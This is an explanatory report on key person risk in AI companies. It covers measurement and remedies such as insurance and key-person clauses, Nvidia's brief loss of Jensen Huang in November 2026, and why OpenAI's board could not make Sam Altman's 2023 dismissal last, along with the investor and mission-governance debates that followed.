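# Key person risk at AI labs after OpenAI's 2023 leadership crisis

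## What key person risk is and how it is measured and limited

Key person risk is the expected harm to an organisation from losing one individual on whom it depends. Insurers, lenders and fund investors use the term, which older texts give as "key man risk". The individual is usually a founder or chief executive, but a scientist or a salesperson who holds the main client relationships can matter as much. In *Who could replace Jensen Haung as Nvidia CEO?* (Silverman, 2026), business adviser Jay Aldebert says that this is the most common weakness in businesses worth $4 million, and that Nvidia had just shown the same weakness at a value of $4 trillion.

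An organisation can lose a key person through death or incapacity, voluntary departure, or dismissal. The usual remedies do not cover all three equally. Insurance, for example, pays out only on death or incapacity.

A company's board of directors, which shareholders normally elect, appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. The board also approves the largest decisions and owes the company legal duties of care and loyalty. Its powers are a form of formal control, which is power granted by law, charters or contracts. Leverage is the power to change a decision without a formal right to do so, for example by withholding money, computing power or labour. Engineers have no vote on who runs the company, but several hundred of them may determine the outcome by threatening to leave together.

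### Expected loss

The basic formula multiplies the probability of losing the person by the fall in value that succession planning cannot prevent:

expected loss = p × L × (1 − s)

Here p is the probability of losing the person in a given year, L is the fall in value if nobody has prepared, and s is the share of that fall a succession plan would prevent.

In an invented example, a company worth $10 billion has a 10% chance of losing its founder this year: 1% through death or incapacity, 6% through resignation and 3% through dismissal. Losing the founder would cost $3 billion without a succession plan, but the company's plan reduces that by a third, to $2 billion. The expected loss is therefore 0.10 × $2 billion, or $200 million a year. A $100 million life and disability policy pays only for death or incapacity, so before premiums it is worth $1 million a year, or 0.5% of the expected loss.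 Improving the succession plan until it saves half of the $3 billion would cut the expected loss by $50 million a year.

The formula treats p and L as independent, but for dismissal they are linked. A board that expects to destroy $2 billion by removing its founder will hesitate, so dismissal becomes less likely as dependence on the founder grows. The calculated risk then shrinks, even though the board can no longer use its main power in practice. This protection is one form of entrenchment, a leader's safety from removal, which can come from voting rights or the cost of finding a replacement.

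### The remedies

**Key person insurance** is a policy that a company buys on an important employee or executive. The company pays the premiums and receives any payout. It must first show the insurer that it would lose money if the person died. The company and the insurer then agree on a sum, commonly based on a multiple of the person's salary, an estimate of the profit that depends on them, or the cost of recruiting and training a successor. If the person dies, the insurer pays that sum regardless of the actual loss. Disability cover extends the policy to incapacity, usually after a waiting period. The policy doesn't cover resignation or dismissal, and a payout for dismissal would compensate the company for its own board's decision.

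A **key-person clause** is a contract term that gives investors or lenders rights if a named person leaves. It is used mainly in private investment funds, where investors commit a sum and the manager calls it in over an investment period of perhaps five years. The clause names one or more people. If they die, leave or stop giving the fund an agreed share of their working time, the manager may no longer call money for new investments. The manager can still call money for fees, for deals already signed and often for support of existing holdings. The investors, or a committee of them, can lift the suspension by accepting a replacement or voting to carry on. The Institutional Limited Partners Association, a trade body for fund investors, recommends in its *ILPA Principles* that the suspension start automatically and become permanent unless a supermajority votes to end it within 180 days.

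A typical clause applies when the key person is absent, whatever the cause, so it can cover all three triggers. It protects money that investors have committed but not yet paid in. It doesn't protect the manager's business, which loses its funding just as it loses its leader. The clause also has force only while investors still hold a good part of the money.

Staff and founders often earn their shares, or "vest", over four years, with nothing in the first twelve months. Anyone who leaves early forfeits the unvested shares. This makes people less likely to leave voluntarily, though it has little effect on a founder who is already rich or fully vested. Contracts may also speed up vesting when the company dismisses someone without cause, which makes dismissal more expensive. California law voids most agreements not to join a competitor, so companies there have to rely mainly on money to keep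 people.

**Succession plans.** An emergency plan names the person who would take over immediately. A long-term plan gives several candidates years of experience in running parts of the business. Both reduce the loss, whatever triggers it. Cultivating a successor is the board's job, but Marketplace's *Nvidia did not have a succession plan. Why?* (2026) notes that chief executives often resist it and boards can become deferential to founders. Some risk remains even with a plan, since *The Jensen Huang problem* (Wahba, 2026) reports that people who succeed founder-CEOs are more likely than their peers to leave early.

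**Risk disclosure.** A company that offers shares to the public in the United States must disclose its material risks in a prospectus and again in its later annual reports. Companies often list dependence on a few executives among these risks. *Jensen Huang and the Price of Betting on One Man* (Singh, 2026) reports that Nvidia's annual filing acknowledged heavy reliance on a longstanding executive team and the danger of poor succession planning. Disclosure lets investors pay less for the shares to account for the dependence, but does not reduce it.

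| Remedy | Death or incapacity | Voluntary departure | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key person insurance | Pays a fixed sum | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| Key-person clause in a fund | Suspends new investment | Suspends new investment | Usually suspends new investment |
| Vesting and retention terms | Little effect | Make leaving costlier | Can make removal costlier |
| Succession plan | Reduces the loss | Reduces the loss | Reduces the loss |
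| Risk disclosure | Warns investors | Warns investors | Warns investors |

### How researchers measure dependence

L is hard to estimate. Comparing companies before and after a change of chief executive does not separate it from changes already under way, because boards tend to dismiss leaders when results are bad, and leaders may resign because they see trouble coming or have a better offer. A sudden death usually has nothing to do with the company's prospects, and investors cannot anticipate it. Illness has similar advantages, and because the leader often comes back, a researcher can compare the same company with the leader present and absent.

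The standard way to measure key person risk at listed companies is the event study. It calculates the "abnormal return", which is the share's return on the day of the news minus the return predicted by its usual relation to the market.

In 1985, Johnson, Magee, Nagarajan and Newman applied this to 53 sudden deaths in *An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths*. Share prices tended to rise when the dead executive was a founder. This fits the idea of entrenchment, as some founders had stayed on longer than shareholders would have liked. In a 2017 paper in the *Strategic Management Journal*, Quigley, Crossland and Campbell studied 240 unexpected deaths of chief executives at US public companies between 1950 and 2009. They found that share price reactions, whether up or down, had grown markedly larger over the period, meaning investors had come to think that it matters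 more who the chief executive is.

Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon measured the effect of a chief executive's absence using company accounts rather than share prices, which reflect investors' beliefs. Their *Do CEOs Matter?* (*Journal of Finance*, 2020) linked hospital records to nearly 13,000 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. Profitability and investment fell when the chief executive was in hospital. The effect was larger for younger chief executives, in growing and family-controlled firms, and in industries that rely heavily on skilled people. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect, which suggests that the harm was specific to the chief executive's absence.

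Becker and Hvide studied the permanent loss of founders in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, a 2013 working paper on Norwegian start-ups. They compared the firms of more than 500 entrepreneurs who died with similar firms whose founders lived. Sales fell by about 60% and employment by about 17% after a founder's death. These effects lasted, and they appeared both in very young firms and in firms that had begun to mature. They were worse where the founder had more education and skill.

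Most of the Danish and Norwegian firms were small, so neither percentage carries over to a company with thousands of staff. The Danish pattern does suggest that fast-growing businesses built on scarce expertise, such as AI companies, are more exposed than most. Estimates based on deaths may also understate the loss from a dismissal, because a dismissed founder can hire away staff, start a rival or campaign to return.

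### Nvidia in November 2026

Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that train and run AI models, and its co-founder Jensen Huang had been its only chief executive until November 2026. On 12 November, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive while keeping her finance post. Harvey Jones became the board's first chair, and the directors began searching for a permanent successor. Eleven days later, on 23 November, the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang in all three roles, Nvidia said, with Jones staying on as chair.

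Even the trigger is hard to classify. Mills (2026) noted in *Jensen Huang, an architect of the AI boom, resigns as Nvidia CEO* that the company gave no reason for Huang's resignation, which followed reports of an emergency board meeting on whether to oust him. The departure was formally voluntary but may have been a dismissal in effect.

The closing moves on the two days come from AsiaOne's *Wall Street ends lower as Nvidia CEO resigns; US yields up* (2026), The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026).

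| | 12 November (resignation) | 23 November (return) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −4.3% | +31.5% |
| S&P 500 | −0.35% | +4.73% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.39% | +6.51% |
| Semiconductor index | −0.5% | +14% |
| Advanced Micro Devices, a rival | +5.9% | +6.9% |

Relative to the S&P 500, Nvidia lost about 4 percentage points on the first day and gained about 27 on the second. If either number measured Jensen Huang's value, the other should be close to it. The first day's figure also depends on when it is measured, because the shares fell as much as 14% at the open before recovering most of the loss, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026).

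One difficulty is that a share price moves only on what investors did not already expect. If they thought an exit 80% likely, for example, the announcement would move the price by only a fifth of the difference between the company's value with its leader and its value without. Nvidia's shares had dropped steeply from their record of 6 October, and by the close on 12 November they traded at 12 times expected earnings, the lowest valuation since 2012, as AsiaOne reported. It is unclear how much of that earlier fall reflected concern about Huang's future.

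The second day has the opposite problem, too much other news. Nvidia had lost nearly 23% the week before, but AI shares in general fell that week on worries about political scrutiny and the borrowing behind AI investment. Futures prices already pointed to a halt in the slide before the reinstatement became public, according to Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026). The US government also gave an assurance that Huang's return raised no national security concern, so investors learned about Nvidia's political position as well as its management. Subtracting the market's movement does not isolate the effect of his return, because Nvidia is large enough to move the index and its customers' shares rose with its own. Advanced Micro Devices gained on both days, which cannot be explained simply by a rival profiting from Huang's absence.

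The episode does not settle whether Huang is replaceable, because eleven days under an interim chief executive were too few to test the question against Nvidia's business. After the mild first-day fall, *Jensen Huang may prove that the 'irreplaceable CEO' is a myth* (Kowitt, 2026) raised the possibility that he was. After the rebound, a Reuters report in The Straits Times quoted a portfolio manager who thought the day had confirmed the idea that Huang was "uniquely important" to the company.

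The case is more informative about succession planning and power. Three former chief executives of large companies told Tully (2026), in *Nvidia had no succession plan when Jensen Huang quit*, that lacking a settled plan was a basic failure of governance. Huang had 60 direct reports and no clear heir, and Kress's published career included no post running a business with its own profit and loss. Yet Huang held only 3.5% of the shares, each carrying one vote. The board had formal control, and had used it to turn down Huang's offer to return days before it reinstated him. Current and former staff, investors and others put pressure on the board by signing a petition, and President Donald Trump pressed for the reinstatement and afterwards took credit for it, as Huamani and Madhani (2026) recount in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. They compare the reversal to OpenAI's reinstatement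 of Sam Altman in 2023. Governance experts told CBS News, for *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026), that the reversal undermined the directors' credibility.

Huang has since told staff that he will carry on without a designated successor, according to media reports summarised in dpa-AFX's *Berichte* (2026). *It Would Be Precisely the Wrong Person Today* (Phillips, 2026) quotes his argument to senators that a successor chosen ten years ago would be the wrong person now. That may well be true of a company that has changed as much as Nvidia, but such a company can revise its choice every year, and it still needs an emergency plan.

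## Why OpenAI's board could not make Altman's removal last

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive and co-founder, on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, although no court order, shareholder vote or contract required them to.

### Who held formal control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 it added a subsidiary that could raise money from investors and pay them capped returns. The nonprofit's board governed the whole group. In November 2023 the board had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. In announcing the dismissal,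 OpenAI (2023) stressed that the independent directors held no equity.

A majority of the board could dismiss the chief executive, and the bylaws let a majority remove a director without notice. Investors had no board seats. Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed $13 billion and could veto mergers and changes of structure under its contract, but it had no vote on who ran the company. Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that the directors had no duty to earn shareholders a return and that shareholders could not vote them out.

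The majority against Altman was new, because three directors had left earlier in 2023. Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, an excerpt from his sworn testimony of 1 October 2025, he thought it unfeasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

That deposition was part of Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit that is the source of most of the inside evidence about the week. Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit's mission, and accused Microsoft of helping them. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

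### From 17 to 22 November

On the night of Thursday 16 November, the four directors other than Altman and Brockman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive, giving her less than a day to prepare. GeekWire, a technology news site, has reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit and reconstructed much of the week.

On Friday, Murati called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman of its decision. The directors dismissed Altman at noon Pacific time, saying publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, resigned that night along with a handful of researchers.

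Altman spent the weekend negotiating with the directors while Nadella and other investors pressed for his return. As an alternative, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary to support him by Saturday evening. On Sunday, Murati told a director that she planned to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Nadella then announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues who joined them.

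On Monday, staff sent the board a letter demanding that it reinstate Altman and Greg Brockman and then resign. Sutskever signed it and apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal, which left three directors still refusing. On Tuesday the two sides agreed on a new board of Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind the dismissal who kept his seat. OpenAI announced Altman's return late that night, when it was already 22 November on the US east coast. Altman accepted an inquiry into his conduct and did not immediately regain his board seat.

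### The allegations and Altman's replies

Before the vote, Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. It opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever testified that he thought dismissal was the right response. Many of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and he admitted he had not checked her accounts with several of the people they concerned.

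McCauley said the directors had "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. In video testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, she said they doubted that they could trust what Altman told them. This was a serious problem because part-time directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know. McCauley and Toner testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Altman responded that ChatGPT was a research preview built on existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months, but he conceded that he probably had not emailed the directors about the release.

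Murati accused Altman of telling different people opposite things and of "creating chaos". But she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Altman told the jury that the dismissal was an "incredible betrayal" and that the board had offered little justification beyond its complaint about candour. Quartz (2026) reported that when he was asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he first answered "I believe so" and then changed this to a plain yes. According to California Insider, he also said that working for Microsoft would have given him a "much easier life", and that he returned at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had filed his suit too late, as Microsoft's law firm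 Dechert (2026) reported, so the verdict did not settle these disputes.

### What put pressure on the board

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed the staff letter, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wrote in the letter, as published by Fox Business, that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, and that they would do so "imminently" if the board did not give way.

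Several senior researchers had already resigned, which made the staff's threat to leave more believable. But the number of signatures probably overstates how many would have left, because signing is easy once most colleagues have signed. A former employee later told Business Insider that the threat was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Another said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars in equity were at stake. These are anonymous recollections from a few people, and the directors could not have known them at the time. The Irish Times reported that the directors were still prepared on Monday to test whether staff would leave.

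Microsoft assured OpenAI's staff that it had a job for every one of them. Nadella confirmed in his deposition that Microsoft put the cost of absorbing the team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that at trial he acknowledged a figure of up to $29 billion but denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. Microsoft could afford this and had a strong motive. Nadella said that hiring the team was not his preferred outcome, but that losing it to competitors would have been the worst one.

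Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage. Nadella told the same court that he had wanted to help the board regain control of its employees (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Both accounts can be true, since Toner was describing the effect of Microsoft's offer and Nadella was explaining why he made it.

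**The tender offer.** Investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, were about to buy shares from employees in a tender offer, a sale that lets staff turn shares in a private company into cash. The price valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The deal was due to close in early December, and the buyers had not yet sent the money. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, judged that the deal was almost certain to fail without Altman. Thrive was still working on it, but assumed he would return.

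This threat was highly believable because the buyers could carry it out by not paying. It gave staff a personal financial reason to want Altman back. It also made leaving expensive, since anyone who moved to Microsoft might lose the sale, which is why Microsoft's willingness to match their equity mattered. Shontell also reported that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the staff petition, so the employees' pressure was not wholly separate from the investors'.

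Some investors talked about suing or writing down their holdings to zero. A lawsuit would have been difficult because the directors had no duty to protect investors' returns, and a write-down alone would not have taken any cash out of OpenAI.

**Computing power.** Training and running large AI models takes many specialised chips. In 2023 OpenAI relied on a single provider for them, as its finance chief Sarah Friar later wrote, and that provider was Microsoft. According to Confino, Microsoft's biggest trump card was that it could withhold this computing power.

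The more plausible danger to OpenAI was that Microsoft would give future computing capacity to a new lab under Altman, not that it would cut OpenAI off. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and that it had diverted scarce computing resources from its own teams. The published messages and testimony show no sign that he threatened to cut OpenAI off, which would have hurt Microsoft because it had built OpenAI's models into its own products and sold access to them. In Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*, Nadella describes trying to assure customers that services would continue. Salesforce also offered to match the pay of OpenAI researchers who resigned, but Microsoft already ran the machines they worked on.

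The board had no replacement whom staff and investors would follow. Murati, the interim CEO, tried to bring Altman back and then signed the letter. When Altman texted her during the crisis to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). Shear promised an independent investigation, but the staff issued their ultimatum anyway.

The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a rival lab, would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that the talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles, and that Toner was the director most supportive of the merger. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner has publicly disputed this, denying that she set up the call or that the other directors favoured a merger. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came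 back. The board could not easily dismiss this warning, because the executives would have had to run the company without him.

### The condition for a lasting removal

A board can dismiss a chief executive with one vote, but the removal lasts only while the directors still believe that keeping the person would cost more than removing them. As an illustration, the condition is:

K > D + q × S

K is the expected harm from keeping the chief executive, and D is the harm from losing that one person. q is the probability that most of the staff will leave too, and S is the additional harm if they do.

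This example uses invented values of 30 for K, 10 for D and 60 for S. If employees who quit would have to find new jobs and give up unvested shares, the board might put q at 20%. The expected harm from removal is then 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22, which is less than 30, so the board keeps to its decision. If a rich company then offers every employee a job on matching terms, q rises to 70% and the expected harm to 52. The directors reverse their decision, even though their opinion of the chief executive has not changed. With these numbers, they do so once q passes one in three.

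The value of S depends on what the directors are trying to protect. OpenAI's stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, benefits all humanity. The executives argued that destroying the company would betray that mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it could be consistent with the mission. A director who thinks this way may accept the company's closure for the sake of the mission.

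Microsoft's offer made closure less likely. The same people could have continued the same work inside a company the nonprofit did not govern, so the offer may have raised S as well as q. This would fit Toner's testimony that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission.

### Three explanations of the reversal

One explanation is that OpenAI depended heavily on Altman himself. The strongest evidence is that Murati, who had complained about his conduct, still feared that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" without him. Blocks of OpenAI's private shares had also been on offer the week before at valuations above $100 billion, but trading in them dried up on the day he was dismissed. However, Murati and investors would have reacted the same way if they had expected staff to follow Altman. OpenAI also did not operate without him for long enough to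 show how much it needed his own skills.

Another possibility is that the board feared losing the staff, money and computing power that Altman could take with him. The order of events supports this, since the directors resisted investors all weekend and appointed Shear on Sunday, but gave way within two days of Microsoft's public offer and the staff letter. Toner's account is direct evidence because she was a director who had voted for the dismissal, although she gave it more than two years later. Microsoft's $25 billion estimate was for the whole team, and Nadella told the court that he had wanted to "hang on to the band". If Altman had left because of a serious illness, there would have been little of this danger, since his colleagues would have had no new lab of his to join.

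The third possible explanation is that the decision was **badly prepared and poorly explained**. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) cites governance experts who said the board was too small, had left out its own chair and had failed to prepare investors. Nadella and Murati both asked for better reasons, and Nadella said he never got clear ones. A message to staff over the weekend ruled out malfeasance and any problem with safety or finances, and attributed the decision to a breakdown in communication. Employees could therefore see how much they stood to lose, but nobody had told them exactly what Altman was accused of.

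The directors had a reason for secrecy, as Sutskever feared that Altman would make the discussions "disappear" if he learned of them. A fuller explanation probably would not have been enough to make the removal last, because the tender offer would still have been in danger and Microsoft would still have had the money and computers to hire OpenAI's staff.

These explanations overlap too much to tell apart from a single case. Altman had negotiated the Microsoft partnership himself, so his personal value and the resources he could take with him were partly the same thing. Employees may have signed the letter out of loyalty, concern for their shares or anger at the board, and their signatures don't show which. A clearer explanation from the board might also have persuaded more of them to stay.

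On balance, the fear of losing staff and resources best explains why the board gave way, and the board's poor preparation helps to explain why opposition became nearly unanimous so fast. The evidence that OpenAI depended on Altman's own abilities is weaker. Sutskever and Murati later left, but revenue still grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, so the company could absorb the loss of senior figures one at a time. However, Altman was in charge throughout that growth, so it does not show how well OpenAI would have done without him.

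## What investors can do about dependence on a founder

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's venture investors had almost no written protection. They held no board seats, and Mathews (2023), in *How OpenAI’s unusual governance structure backfired*, found no sign of a key-person clause in investment materials from earlier that year. Those materials may not have covered every investor's contract.

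A standard key person clause suspends only money not yet paid in, so it would have had little effect at OpenAI in 2023. Firms such as Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and Tiger Global had bought their shares through tender offers, so their cash had gone to the sellers and they had no further instalments to withhold.

Investors who have already paid need a different right, such as the right to sell their shares back to the company if the founder leaves. That right would have been worth little in November 2023, because OpenAI was spending more than it earned and would have had to find billions of dollars just as it lost its leader and perhaps most of its staff. Its operating company was also a Delaware limited liability company, which by law cannot pay its owners if doing so would leave its debts larger than its assets. A right to advance notice would have been cheaper and more useful,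 but it would have given Altman's allies time to organise, which the directors were trying to prevent.

Microsoft was in a different position because it had not finished paying. Semafor reported on 18 November 2023 that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion Microsoft pledged that January, and that much of the pledge was cloud computing credit. A key-person clause would have given Microsoft a formal right to stop paying, but Microsoft already had the leverage, which Mathews traced mainly to its operating relationship with OpenAI.

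The unfinished Thrive tender offer worked much like a key-person clause, since the buyers could decline to pay if Altman did not return. Employees who hoped to sell their shares would have lost that chance, although it was the directors who had removed him. An explicit key-person clause in a tender offer would have the same flaw.

### Which departures should trigger a clause

A clause that applies on dismissal protects investors against losing the founder, but it also penalises the board for dismissing one. In the condition for a lasting removal, it adds a term F, the harm from any funding that investors may then withdraw:

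K > D + q × S + F

In the earlier invented example, keeping the chief executive would cost 30 and removing them would cost 22, so the board went ahead with the removal. If the clause puts funding worth 10 at risk, removing them costs 32 instead, and the board keeps a chief executive it believes it should dismiss. This also hurts investors, who rely on the board to find out when the chief executive is misleading them.

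| Trigger | Who controls it | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Death or incapacity | Nobody | None |
| Resignation | The founder | Gives the founder a threat to use against the board |
| Removal for cause | The board, if it can prove cause | Penalises the board for acting on misconduct |
| Removal without cause | The board | Penalises the board for any other dismissal |

"Cause" in an executive's contract usually means something like fraud, a serious crime or a wilful breach of duty. As a trigger, removal for cause is the worst for oversight, because it makes dismissal expensive when the grounds are strongest. A better clause applies only to removal without cause. Even that would probably not have helped OpenAI's directors. They complained of a lack of candour, and a message to staff ruled out malfeasance, so they might have had to argue before an arbitrator that they had cause, long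 after the money stopped.

Resignation looks safer because the founder makes the decision, but a founder can threaten to resign whenever the board objects to something, and boards often let a leader resign to avoid a public dismissal. Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia, as Mills reported it, may have been such a case. A short suspension that ends as soon as the board appoints a permanent successor can limit the damage.

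A key person clause leaves the board's oversight fully intact only if it is limited to the founder's death or incapacity. Also covering resignation, with a short suspension of funding, is a reasonable compromise. Investors who want an independent board have to go without protection against the founder's dismissal, even though that is how OpenAI lost Altman.

Vesting would not have given Altman a financial reason to stay at OpenAI, because he had no unvested shares to forfeit. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, note that OpenAI barred its independent directors, who then included Altman, from holding a financial interest in the company.

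### What investors gained after the crisis

Microsoft received the right to appoint a board observer, who attends meetings but cannot vote. Microsoft had learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before he did. An observer might have given it earlier warning, but could not have stopped the vote or prepared a successor.

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, saying that the new board had made enough progress. Competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union were examining Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI at the time. OpenAI then ended observer seats and offered its main investors regular briefings. The seat had given Microsoft more influence for about eight months but did not reduce OpenAI's dependence on Altman.

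Investors gained a stronger right in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, which raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* (2024), OpenAI would have to repay the money with 9% interest if it did not change its structure within two years. If the rate was annual, OpenAI would have owed about $7.8 billion after two years.

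A refusal by the nonprofit's directors to restructure would have triggered this term even if Altman had stayed. His departure alone would not have triggered it, so it was not a key-person clause. The term put financial pressure on the only people who could dismiss him. The Japanese investor SoftBank later attached a similar condition to new funding, as Fried and Reiter recount. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, removing the cap on investors' returns, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that the nonprofit keep control.

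Reuters reported that OpenAI asked investors in its 2024 funding round not to fund five rivals, including one that Sutskever had founded. The request bears on key person risk because it could make it harder for a departing leader to raise money, though it would not have restricted Microsoft's hiring in 2023.

### Two labs financed on their founders' reputations

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, a technology investor, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. Reuters reported that the company raised $1 billion that September at a valuation of about $5 billion, when it had around ten employees. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, according to the Financial Times, without having a product. Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and started Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in July 2025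 at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had released a product. Both companies had little else to value, so investors were mostly paying for the founders and the researchers they could attract.

Investors in Thinking Machines also gave up the usual means of replacing the founder. The Information reported in 2025 that Murati's board vote outweighed all the other directors' votes combined. Safe Superintelligence has not published its founders' voting rights.

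Both labs soon lost co-founders. Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in June 2025, after Meta had tried to buy the company, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. At Thinking Machines, Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. A Fortune report cited by Fried and Reiter described the January departures as part of a "wave of defections". Murati replaced Zoph with Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the PyTorch machine-learning software.

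Both companies carried on, so neither depended completely on the people who left. Losing Sutskever or Murati would be harder to withstand, and that has not happened. Murati's voting power nearly eliminates the risk that the board will dismiss her, but it does not reduce the risk that she will die or resign, and it could not stop her colleagues from leaving.

Large investors can also protect themselves by backing the people who leave. Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia held OpenAI shares and also invested in Safe Superintelligence, and Andreessen Horowitz led the Thinking Machines round. An investor with stakes in both the old lab and the new one loses less when a founder moves. This doesn't protect the old lab, which may become even more dependent on its founder, because a founder who can easily raise money elsewhere can more credibly threaten to leave.

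### Who decides between mission and profit

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have an unusual built-in conflict. Each company raises money from investors but lets people those investors did not choose, whom Fried and Reiter call "guardians", decide how much profit to sacrifice for its mission. Critics usually worry that guardians will give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also sacrifice too much profit, because investors cannot replace them and they are not rewarded for achieving the mission.

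Fried and Reiter use the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's as their model. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted an 11-seat board on which nine directors chose their own successors and oversaw the social mission. In July 2021 the board announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract because it objected to sales in the occupied territories. American states sold Unilever securities, and the group lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories. The directors had harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted, a result that Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

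Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board put investors' money at risk, Altman stayed, and Sutskever and Murati later left to found competitors. The harm to the mission is harder to establish than the danger to investors. The directors' public complaint was about candour, and Fried and Reiter accept that safety may not have been the motive. Sutskever and Murati had both signed the letter demanding Altman's return, so the failed dismissal may not be why they left. The comparison also covers only three companies, and Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

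The claim that investors lack final authority fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. At Anthropic, trustees with no financial stake choose most of the directors, but a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch". They could not determine how large the majority must be, and they expect investors to use the switch only when removing the trustees would not look improper.

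*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, makes almost the reverse argument. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" for the way public companies shed social commitments under pressure from takeovers and shareholders. The chapter argues that AI labs guarded against shareholders but overlooked employees and suppliers, "superstakeholders" who also hold equity and can cripple a company by withdrawing. OpenAI's valuation nearly tripled between two share sales about a year apart, which gave staff a strong reason to protect the price.

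The two arguments conflict over what guardians are likely to do and over the remedy. Fried and Reiter fear that an insulated board will damage the company, so they favour letting investors remove the board. According to the amoral drift argument, such a board is too weak, and the risk comes from people whose labour or computing power it cannot replace.

The events of November 2023 partly support both arguments. OpenAI's directors could start the crisis because investors had no vote, as Fried and Reiter would expect, but they could not prevail because staff and Microsoft had leverage, which is the core of the amoral drift argument. The difference in duration between this crisis and the one at Ben & Jerry's also favours that argument. Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's, yet its dispute with the company's independent directors lasted more than four years. OpenAI's board gave way in five days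 because OpenAI, unlike an ice cream company, could not replace most of its staff and suppliers.

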